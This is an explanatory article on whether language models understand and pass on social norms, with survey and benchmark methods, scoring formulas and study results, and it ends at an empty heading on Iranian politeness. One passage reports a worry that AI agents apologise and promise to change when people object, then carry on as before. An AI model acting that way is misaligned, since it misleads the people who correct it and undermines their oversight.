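# Social norms in large language models: do more capable models understand and transmit them better?

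## What is a social norm, and what would it take for a model to understand one?

A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten rule about which behaviour is appropriate in which situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn a lot about these rules from their training text, and people can then ask them for help with a condolence note, a wedding speech or an awkward email to a manager. Researchers want to know whether generally more capable models also understand norms better, and whether people adopt norms from the models they use. To answer either question, they must first define what it means to understand a norm.

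### Norms, conventions, values and culture

Laughing is usually fine on a bus but not at a funeral. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases in a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 everyday behaviours in ten situations from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Some also said whether a person who disapproved would mainly find the behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Judgements of vulgarity depended almost entirely on the behaviour, with the situation accounting for only 9% of the variation, but the situation accounted for 60% of the variation in judgements of inconsiderateness. A norm of this kind applies to a behaviour in a particular setting, so knowing how people feel about laughter in general is little help in predicting how they would judge it at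 a funeral.

Conventions are closely related to norms. People follow a convention because others do, and they have no reason to deviate from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of putting the fork to the left of the plate. Following a norm often goes against a person's immediate interest, as when someone holds back a joke during a eulogy. Some rules are both conventions and norms, such as driving on the correct side of the road. Brushing your teeth in the morning is neither, because most people do it and would do so whether or not they expected anyone else to.

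Values are broader than norms. A value is a preference about how to live, such as religiosity or individual freedom, and doesn't specify how to behave in a particular situation, such as on a bus. But values and norms are related. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity have more permissive everyday norms overall, but stricter norms against behaviour that people find inconsiderate. Someone who knew a country's values could guess what its norms are like in general and still get a particular rule wrong.

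Culture contains all of these. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of research on language technology, defines culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from people's interactions within a society. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) emphasises transmission, describing culture as information that passes between people through behaviour instead of genes.

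### What people do, what they approve of, and what happens to offenders

Social scientists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of. The two usually coincide. In the 90-society survey, the more common people thought a behaviour was in a given situation, the more appropriate they rated it, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. Eriksson and colleagues point out that each may influence the other, since norms shape behaviour and people also infer that common behaviour is right.

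The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two exceptions, though. In an old study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. In the other case, an anthropologist reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share a catch. Hardly anyone was sharing, but the norm of sharing still explained what they did. The entry also sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. A system that only counted how often things happen would miss the second belief.

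Sanctions, which are words or actions that convey approval or disapproval, often back that expectation. They range from a raised eyebrow to gossip, exclusion and violence. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use sanctions to distinguish norms from other regularities. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same pool, the landscape explains the regularity, so it isn't a norm. They propose testing whether a regularity is a norm by removing the group members' ability to reward or punish one another and seeing whether the regularity disappears. They add that a norm could have been different. For example, in more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village split the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

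Sanctions can't fully explain norms, because people follow norms even when nobody could catch them breaking one, and some norms carry no penalty at all. Anagnou and Salge allow for this by still counting a regularity as a norm if the community once enforced it.

### The theory of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most developed attempt to connect all this to AI. Its notion of appropriateness covers norms, which govern dealings with strangers, as well as the private understandings of friends and families. It starts from five properties that any account of appropriateness has to explain.

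Appropriateness depends on context, which includes the situation, people's roles and their culture. A man may joke about his father's faults, but a friend who agrees too heartily has said something wrong. Appropriateness is also partly arbitrary, because a community could have settled on a different rule. Such rules can still matter greatly to the people who hold them. Russian religious dissenters, for example, accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.

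People mostly apply these rules automatically, as when they lower their voices on entering a building. Applying them takes more effort in unfamiliar settings, as in a story that Leibo and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, calls an old college friend without hesitating. If she were stranded in Tokyo, she would hesitate to call a Japanese friend she knew equally well, because she wouldn't know whether he would welcome the call or whether he would feel obliged to entertain her.

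Norms can also change, sometimes quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority of about 25% was enough to shift a whole group to a new convention. Finally, sanctions sustain norms, and they affect bystanders as well as offenders. For example, someone who missed a funeral can learn not to laugh at one by hearing that the aunts criticized a cousin who did.

The theory explains these properties with a single mechanism, the completion of patterns. A person facing a choice in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in this kind of situation? Leibo and colleagues write the probability of an action *a* as *p*(*a* | *z*(*o*, *m*)), where *o* is what the person observes, *m* is memory, and *z* is the person's picture of the situation, formed from both. A person is sensitive to convention if changing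 their memories so that others did *b* instead of *a* makes *a* less likely, and *b* more likely than *a*. For example, someone whose every memory of "hello" became "duck duck duck" would start greeting people that way. A person is sensitive to sanctions if adding disapproval to a memory of *a* makes *a* less likely. A norm is behaviour encouraged by a pattern of approval or disapproval that people across most of the society keep up because others do.

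Leibo and colleagues deliberately describe human beings as resembling language models, and they say that such a theory should be judged by its usefulness. It is useful here because it shows how much of social life could depend on prediction. But because the theory assumes that people and models are alike, it can't be evidence that the two understand norms in the same way.

### How a model acquires norms

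A language model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Suppose a story reads "She began to laugh during the eulogy, and her aunt glared." A model that gives "glared" a higher probability than "applauded" will predict this text better, so training strengthens the internal patterns that lead to that prediction. No one has to label the passage or write down the rule against laughing during a eulogy. Over billions of sentences, the model learns how people behave in different situations and how others react.

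Post-training turns the resulting text predictor, which researchers call a base model, into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Leibo and colleagues compare these raters to a jury rather than an electorate, because the company can give them a rubric and ask them to apply it regardless of their own tastes. Post-training therefore teaches the model how to behave in a particular role, and the company that designs the role has the most influence over that behavior.

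Neither stage of training much resembles the way a child learns norms. Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a human custom that a model follows. People once enforced the custom on one another, and the model reproduces it without having belonged to their community. Their example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who gave models questions they could answer correctly on their own, but listed in the prompt several other participants who had all given the same wrong answer. The models often gave that answer too, although the "participants" were lines of text that could neither approve nor object. Training the models to follow instructions weakened this tendency, which suggests that it came from pre-training. Anagnou and Salge accept that rewarding a model for preferred answers is a form of social enforcement. However, this enforcement stops when the company releases the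 model, while the habit remains.

The corpus also has predictable gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. For example, they are more likely to mention laughter at a funeral when someone laughed than when nobody did. There are also rules that people can't put into words, even though they recognise a breach at once. Leibo and colleagues call these implicit norms, and give as examples how close to stand to someone in conversation and how much to tip.

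Some errors may come from these gaps. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimate how Americans would rate 555 combinations of behaviour and situation on a scale from 0 to 9. Its largest error was for waving to a friend in one's own room, which it estimated at 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The second largest was for reading in church (2.73 against 6.43). Both behaviours are harmless and few writers would bother to defend them, so a lack of text saying they are acceptable is a plausible cause. That doesn't obviously explain why the model overestimated the rating for drinking water at a job interview (7.85 against 5.39), and a few of the combinations are odd enough that the human raters may have pictured different scenes.

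### Four achievements that "understanding" can refer to

One skill is predicting a group's judgement. GPT-4.5 made some errors, but its estimates were closer to the American average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. However, the model was told to estimate the average, while each person gave their own rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people judging appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, but they still distinguish this skill from human-like social understanding.

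Eriksson and colleagues found that societies rank the 150 combinations in broadly similar order, and that the differences between societies are fairly small. A model could therefore give the same answers for every country and still be roughly right in each. To show that it knows how cultures differ, it has to get the departures from the common pattern right. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tests this and finds that models understate the differences and get some of them wrong.

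A model may also know a norm but fail to act on it. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful birthday message and mentions halfway through that the recipient lost her husband last week. The model has to notice, without being asked, that norms of mourning apply. Liu and colleagues observe that a model's answers to direct questions don't always match its behaviour in conversation. Anagnou and Salge similarly worry that models working as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may apologise and promise to change when others object to their behaviour, then carry on as before. People are inconsistent in this way too, so the inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a model lacks real knowledge of the norm.

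A model can also act inappropriately because it lacks context rather than because it ignores a norm. A chatbot often has no information about who is typing, why, or whether other people can see the screen. Leibo and colleagues think this is a large part of why chatbots sound like corporate helplines, since bland language is the safest choice when the audience is unknown. Giving the model the missing context might help more than teaching it more norms.

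The last achievement is to pass a norm on, which, unlike the others, can only be shown with evidence from people. A model has transmitted a norm if its users judge or behave differently afterwards. The model needn't understand the norm, just as an outdated etiquette book can teach its readers a rule that nobody else keeps. It needn't state the rule either. Leibo and colleagues imagine a user who tries out extremist jokes on a companion chatbot, meets no objection, and may conclude that such jokes are acceptable. This is a conjecture about how transmission could happen, and testing the chatbot's knowledge would neither confirm nor refute it.

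### Two expectations about more capable models

Capability here means general ability, which researchers gauge by training computation, model size or scores on general tests. On one view, cultural understanding improves along with other abilities as capability grows. The best argument for this view is that an earlier problem has disappeared. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw out stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, because writing such common sense into a robot's goals looked hopeless. Leibo and colleagues note that language models have this knowledge, having learned it from text along with grammar and geography. GPT-4.5's success with everyday norms also supports this view. If norms are regularities in how people write about one another, a better learner of regularities should pick up more of them, including the rarer norms of smaller societies.

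The opposing view is that more capable models improve mainly on norms that people have documented well and that developers reward. Liu and colleagues' review of 127 publications cites many studies in which models' values match those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations better than those of others, and it describes many of the available cultural datasets as small. Even a more capable model can't learn a custom that left no trace in its training text, and a company that rewards only one helpful, inoffensive manner does little to teach a model any other. Strimling and colleagues found that models from three companies tended to make the same mistakes, as one would expect if the gaps lay in the text that all of them learned from. On this view, newer models should keep getting better at judging whether laughter is appropriate on an American bus, but improve far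 less at judging behaviour at a funeral in a society that seldom appears in their training text.

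## How do researchers measure what a model knows about a culture?

To find out whether stronger models know more about norms, researchers usually ask people and models the same questions and score how closely the answers match. The questions range from how important religion is to what small children eat as a snack, so a high score can mean quite different things.

### Value surveys

Many studies borrow questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) present the survey to a model as a partly completed questionnaire. In one example, the completed answers describe a working-class millennial woman in rural Bangladesh who has a primary education and considers religion very important. The next question is how important family is in her life, with four options from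 "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers record the probability the model gives each option and compare these probabilities with the answers of real respondents who fit the same description. They use a question only if at least 30 such people answered it.

Researchers also commonly use the Value Survey Module, whose 24 questions place a country on six scales devised by Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. They often use "cultural alignment" to mean how closely a model's answers to such surveys match those of a named population, whether or not those answers are morally right.

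What a question measures depends on whether the prompt names a population. If the prompt doesn't specify a respondent, the model gives its default answer to the question about family. Answering for a woman in Bangladesh requires some knowledge of Bangladesh. A model could do that well even if its default answers resemble those of Americans, so a poor match between its default answers and a population's doesn't prove that it lacks knowledge of that population.

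### Everyday scenarios

It is hard to infer from a society's values whether people may laugh on a bus, so tests of norms use particular situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* has a model imagine that people from a named society rated a behaviour, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The model must reply only with its estimate of their average rating. The prompt specifies that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. The researchers ask each question five times and average the replies. The human ratings used for comparison come from Eriksson and colleagues' survey of 90 societies.

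NormAd tests models on etiquette in 75 countries by asking them to judge whether a character's behaviour in a short story is socially acceptable. In one story, which *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reproduces, Sarah arrives at a gathering at a friend's house and greets everyone individually before she sits down. These judgements are easy to mark, but when two countries both accept a behaviour, they can't show whether one accepts it more readily.

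The meaning of "acceptable" in an answer key is also somewhat ambiguous. Liu and colleagues note that research on language technology often overlooks the difference between descriptive morality (what a group believes is right) and normative morality (what is right). Asking a model to predict the average rating avoids this problem, because the survey responses determine the correct answer.

### Facts and etiquette

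*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 500 questions about daily life, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The researchers wrote the questions with local people and collected answers in 16 countries and regions, usually from five people in each. In the short-answer version, a model gets the point if its reply matches any of the local answers. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most common local answer and the wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model can't pass by knowing only what children eat in general.

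CulturalBench has 1,696 multiple-choice questions about 45 regions, on subjects from food preferences to greeting etiquette. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reports that people answer 92.4% of them correctly, which gives a human baseline for models. It also argues that such tests rely on generic statements about a country, so a model may earn points for repeating stereotypes.

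Tests of cultural facts, such as which snacks children usually eat, give only indirect evidence of what a model knows about norms. Breaking a norm may cause offence, as when a guest greets only half the room, but nobody disapproves of a child who eats an unusual snack.

### Open-ended tasks

Other researchers let people and models answer in their own words. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used answers from a survey that asked people in nine countries which artifacts, practices or other attributes they consider most important in their culture. One French respondent named bread, wine and cheese, the beret, and a way of talking with many gestures and a grumbling tone. A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, communication and religious rituals, which gave each country a profile of what its people mention most.

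The researchers then had three models describe the same countries, with 425 responses per country from each model, and used another automatic rater to find the same categories in the responses. They compared the two profiles using correlation, cosine similarity (how closely the profiles point in the same direction) and mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large differences.

Automatic coding makes a study of this size feasible but adds a source of error. Team members checked 258 of the labelled survey answers and judged 97% of the labels accurate, but this check would not necessarily catch missing labels, and the team relied on Google Translate for some languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models tested, also rated the models' responses. The survey question may have influenced people's answers, since it mentions "artifacts" first, and architecture and physical spaces made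 up 45% of the labels on average.

Local people can do the scoring instead. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human judges scored 1,415 open-ended answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria. In *TALES* (2025), people looked for misrepresentations of culture in stories written by models. Human judges can notice when a real custom is out of place in a story, but they are slow and expensive and don't always agree. *CultureForest* (2026) tries to combine the approaches. Its tasks range from multiple choice to free writing, and a small model trained for the purpose checks the free answers.

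### Four ways to score the answers

Suppose that people in society *i* give a behaviour an average rating of *h*ᵢ and that a model estimates it at *m*ᵢ. The simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the model's mistakes over *n* estimates:

MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|

An error of zero is perfect, and the error is in the same units as the rating scale. Researchers can average over societies for one behaviour, as here, or over many behaviours within one society.

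The compression ratio compares how widely the two sets of ratings spread across societies, using the standard deviation (SD):

Compression ratio = SD(*m*) / SD(*h*)

A ratio of 1 means that the model's estimates differ between societies as much as the human ratings do. The model understates the differences between societies if the ratio is below 1 and exaggerates them if it is above 1.

A model could get the size of the differences right and still attach them to the wrong societies. The cross-cultural correlation tests for this. With *M* and *H* as the averages of the model's estimates and the human ratings across societies, it is:

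*r* = Σ (*m*ᵢ − *M*)(*h*ᵢ − *H*) / √[Σ (*m*ᵢ − *M*)² × Σ (*h*ᵢ − *H*)²]

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. A high value means the model gives higher estimates for the societies that are more accepting, even if all its estimates are too high or too close together. Researchers usually calculate the compression ratio and the correlation for each behaviour, then average over behaviours.

These three scores use averages. When a survey offers several options, researchers can compare the whole distribution of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a share *p*ⱼ of people choose option *j* and the model gives it probability *q*ⱼ, then:

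KL = Σ *p*ⱼ × log(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. Suppose a group splits evenly between "very important" and "rather important", but the model gives these options 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.51.

Ziems and colleagues prefer this measure to accuracy because a model can often score well on accuracy by always predicting the most popular opinion, which ignores minorities. Among their larger models, the lowest average divergence was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar.

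### A worked example

Imagine that three societies rate a behaviour 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0, and that a model estimates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.0.

| Society | Human rating | Model's estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The errors add up to 2.2, so the mean absolute error is 2.2 / 3, or about 0.73. The model's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, a fifth of the human ratings' 1.0, so the compression ratio is 0.2.

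The correlation uses each value's difference from its column's average. The human ratings average 0, so they stay at 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0. The estimates average 0.2 and become 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The products of the pairs add up to 0.2. The squares add up to 2 for the human ratings and 0.08 for the estimates, and the square root of 2 × 0.08 is 0.4. The correlation is therefore 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The model correctly puts C last but wrongly puts B ahead of A.

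A model that answered 0.0 for every society would have a mean absolute error of only 0.67, which is better than the first model's score, yet its answers would show no knowledge of how the societies differ. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found this problem in practice: models' estimates for all countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. It concludes that distance from the true values is not a sufficient test, and also considers how far each country's estimate is from the model's global average.

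### How a model can do well in every society and miss the differences

The gap between the scores widens with several behaviours. Suppose people in society A rate talking at a party 2.0, reading in a restaurant 0.8 and shouting at a funeral −2.2, while people in society B rate them 2.2, 0.2 and −1.8. A model estimates 2.1, 0.5 and −2.0 for both societies.

Within each society, the model ranks the three behaviours correctly. Its estimates correlate with the human ratings at 0.99, with a mean absolute error of 0.2. But they don't reflect that B is less tolerant of the reader and more tolerant of the shouting. The compression ratio is zero for all three behaviours, and the cross-cultural correlation is undefined because the estimates don't vary between societies.

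Societies rank behaviours in broadly similar order, so a model that has learned only a worldwide average for each behaviour will look well informed about any country that researchers test by itself. To find out whether the model knows anything specific about individual countries, researchers have to compare its answers for several countries on the same behaviour.

### Countries, averages and samples

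Almost all these tests treat a country as a culture, which misses variation within it. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north, so "How do Chinese people eat it?" has no single answer. Researchers know about this problem. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to define a culture, and 28% mentioned that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group.

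Even a well-chosen group can disagree, and an average can hide this. If everyone in one society rates a behaviour 0, and another society splits evenly between −2.5 and +2.5, both have an average of 0. The difference matters to anyone planning to do it in public. Researchers can detect such a split with the KL divergence if they have the full distribution, but not with the mean absolute error, the compression ratio or the cross-cultural correlation when these are calculated from averages. People also disagree on questions of fact. In Myung and colleagues' test, the most popular answer to a question had an average of 3.16 votes out of a possible five. Their multiple-choice version leaves out questions on which every answer had just one vote, which is sensible for marking but removes some of the disagreement.

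The people surveyed may also not represent their societies. The ratings from 90 societies come from convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. On average, 70% were students and the mean age was 28. A model that correctly estimated the views of a whole country could lose points for disagreeing with that country's students. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares the same samples' values with those in largely representative surveys. The correlations across societies ranged from 0.73 for freedom of choice to 0.85 for belief in God. That is good evidence that the samples capture broad differences in values between countries, but there may be no equally good check for norms.

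Small samples also create noise. The researchers split each society's respondents into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they calculated that even a model with perfect knowledge would reach a cross-cultural correlation of only about 0.90. Noise also inflates the spread of the human ratings, which exaggerates a model's compression. Both effects can be corrected for, and any study that ignores them will slightly underrate the models.

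### Wording and format

A person who values family highly will probably say so whether "very important" comes first or last in the list of options, but a model's answer can change. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A study could therefore mistake an effect of the question's format for a cultural leaning.

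The researchers also re-examined a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed such preferences when it had to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

Both experiments asked for a model's own preferences, which may be less stable than its estimates of what other people think. In the 90-society comparison, the main findings held for all four models when researchers reworded the question and when they separately switched to a scale from 0 to 100. The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Answers to factual questions can also be unstable. *MSQA* (2026), a test of local cultural knowledge in 11 languages, put the same questions to models up to 32 times and found a gap between their best and worst attempts.

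Multiple-choice tests raise a different worry, which is that a model may recognise the right answer, or eliminate the other options, without being able to produce the answer itself. *MyCulture* (2025), a test about Malaysia, reports that scores fell by at least 17% without the options. In the Igbo test, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. Open answers are harder to mark, though. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic marking rejects some correct answers that use an unexpected form of a word.

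### Can anyone score culture as a list of facts?

Some critics think that better samples and prompts wouldn't solve the main problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that people create culture by interacting, so a fixed list of facts leaves out the process that matters. They describe an exchange between two Latina students at an American high school. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't that good. The girls belong to rival gangs and are arguing about who counts as authentically Mexican. A model could know that many Mexican Americans speak Spanish and still miss the insult.

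Zhou and colleagues also doubt that text about a culture is a good source of facts about it. Someone who writes that people in Pittsburgh are unpretentious is repeating an image that comes from the city's immigrant, working-class past, though many residents now work in health care or universities. Datasets built from such remarks mostly record stereotypes and omit what people don't think to mention. A model tested on them could be marked wrong for accurately describing how people live today.

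Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, argues that models favour common cultural expressions over rare ones, and that evaluations based on Hofstede's scales or the WVS are too narrow to deal with this. The title refers to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities and in doing so favours the most likely outputs. Mwesigwa proposes that researchers start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", and so look at the circumstances in which a practice has meaning for the people involved. The position paper doesn't offer a test that would put this idea into practice.

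These arguments are convincing about full cultural competence, but they are a weaker reason to stop measuring. Zhou and colleagues say they aren't dismissing the usefulness of existing datasets, and they suggest a more modest goal, localisation, in which developers adapt a particular product to a particular audience. For example, a shopping assistant that avoids food forbidden by a customer's religion needs certain facts, and researchers can test whether it has them. Khan and colleagues likewise deny that their results make cultural evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to break their own findings.

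Imperfect measures can also support comparisons between models. If an older and a newer model answer the same questions about the same 90 societies, both are compared with the same sample of students, grouped by the same crude national boundaries. An improvement in the cross-cultural correlation would then be informative even if the absolute score meant little.

Comparing two models on a flawed test is fair only if the flaws affect both equally. A short-answer test may penalise a model that tends to write long sentences, and a newer model may have seen the published questions during training. The question format can also change which model looks best. The open model GPT-OSS 120B came third on the multiple-choice questions in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, but human judges found only 3.4% of its open-ended answers fully correct.

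## How well do models judge what is appropriate in one society?

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where Strimling and colleagues paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make their 555 scenarios. The behaviours range from talking and reading to belching, flirting and taking a selfie, and the situations include a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. In January 2023 they recruited 555 Americans online, aiming for a balance of gender, age, education and political views. Each person rated a random selection of scenarios on the scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario.

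In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario to two decimal places, using essentially the same prompt as in the later 90-society comparison. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages, and their average error of 0.68 points was smaller than any participant's.

GPT-4.5 had a small advantage because it could answer in decimals, while participants could only answer in whole numbers. If the average is 6.5, a whole number misses it by at least half a point. But when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers, it still beat 553 of the 555 participants. They repeated the test with three newer models in August 2025. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Communications AI & Computing* in 2026.

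| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates followed the human averages more closely than GPT-4.5's, explaining 91% of the variance, but its average error was larger. Strimling and colleagues conclude that knowing how norms relate to one another and placing them correctly on a scale are separate abilities that needn't improve together. Claude Sonnet 4 had an obvious problem with the scale, since its answers clustered at a few values such as 4.25 and 6.75.

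### Mistakes that models share

The three newer models didn't share GPT-4.5's largest error, which was about waving to a friend in one's own room. All three came within 1.2 points of the human rating, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched it. A lack of text about such a harmless act therefore can't fully explain GPT-4.5's error.

Four models misjudged how appropriate people consider reading in church. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it 1.5 to 4.1 points too low, while GPT-5 rated it 1.6 points too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service, whereas the participants thought of reading hymns and prayers.

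All four models rated kissing at the movies as too appropriate, perhaps because fiction often includes such kisses and seldom mentions the people sitting nearby. They also all rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low. The word "mumbling" usually implies criticism, but it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

These explanations are guesses, and some of the errors may come from unclear questions. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate moral scenarios and say how confusing they were. Models agreed better with people on scenarios that people found clear. The researchers also criticise an earlier test for including items such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." Nothing in the American norms study is that strange, but "write at a job interview" could mean taking notes, filling in a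 form or ignoring the interviewer. Three models rated it at least 2.4 points too high, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 3.7 points too low.

Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. Some correlation is inevitable, because an unusual sample of raters would make every model look wrong in the same direction, but the human averages are precise enough that this probably accounts for only about 0.1. The rest suggests that the models have learned similar misconceptions or interpret certain phrases differently from people.

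When chatbots share errors, a second one's agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it appears. Shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. If four equally accurate models made unrelated errors, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would fall by only about a fifth, and no number of similar models could reduce it by more than about 30%. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found that averages across models soon stopped improving as the groups grew, while averages across people kept improving. Large groups that mixed models and people did best.

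### Is it fair to compare a model with one person?

In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, a blog post about the American study, Haggstrom (2025) argues that the comparison is rigged in favour of humans because human answers define the correct answer. But the instructions favour the model, because only the model was asked for the average answer.

Suppose five people rate singing on a bus 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Their average is 4, and they miss it by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points, or 1.6 on average. A model that answers 4.7 misses by 0.7, which is closer than four of the five. The person who answered 4 is closer than the model here, but to stay ahead they would need similarly typical opinions about flirting, whistling and all the other behaviors. The person who answered 7 may know that most people are less tolerant of singing, but they were asked only for their own opinion.

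Strimling and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this advantage. With about 40 ratings per scenario, the human averages had a median standard error of 0.32. Individual ratings of a typical scenario therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, one person's rating misses the average by about 1.6 points, and the mean of *n* people's ratings misses it by about 1.6/√*n*. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is about what one would expect from the mean of six people. That is impressive for a single estimate, but it is a much smaller advantage than beating all 555 participants suggests.

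Researchers can compare models with people more fairly by pooling people's answers, since the median of a group's predictions is usually more accurate than one person's. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* reports that AI models beat the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts at predicting how answers to different personality questions are related. It also compares the models with the median of the laypeople's predictions and the median of the experts' predictions.

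Strimling and colleagues argue in defence that people who rate appropriateness report a shared standard. Someone who loves to sing, for example, can still say that singing on a bus is inappropriate. If raters do report a shared standard, every rating is an estimate of what the model had to predict, and a person whose rating is far from the average has probably misjudged the standard.

This is plausible for many everyday norms, but people's own views can differ from what they think others believe, as with the landlords who underestimated one another's tolerance. Some raters may also know the majority view and reject it. The researchers recognise the problem and suggest giving people and models the same task in future studies.

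Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most other people would. To score well on common sense, a respondent had to share the majority's opinions and predict them correctly. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person, and the best one beat only 64.5% of the participants. Scoring against the human majority might have favored the people, but the results held up under an alternative method designed to address this.

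The study doesn't refute the American one, because many of its statements were facts or proverbs rather than norms, the answers were yes or no, and most of the models were older. But it does show that models don't always outperform individuals when both answer the same questions. Their advantage also varies by society. In the 90-country follow-up, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, GPT-5 and three newer models beat between 46% and 82% of respondents on average, depending on the country.

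### Knowing how much people disagree

An accurate average can still hide disagreement between people. To estimate this disagreement, many researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat the variation in its answers as variation between people. Dillion and colleagues found that asking the model directly for the standard deviation, or for the share of people who would choose each answer, worked better. The models predicted the amount of disagreement relatively well but were poor at judging when their own estimates were likely to be wrong.

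*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studied conflicts between a norm and a personal preference, with less encouraging results. In one scenario, a diner in the United States can leave the customary tip of 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. In a study of people from five countries, participants agreed with one another least when judging situations in their own country. The models could match the majority's choice, but the correlation between their uncertainty and people's was at most 0.24. Most of the models in the main experiments were small, so stronger ones might do better.

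### Ritual politeness in Iran

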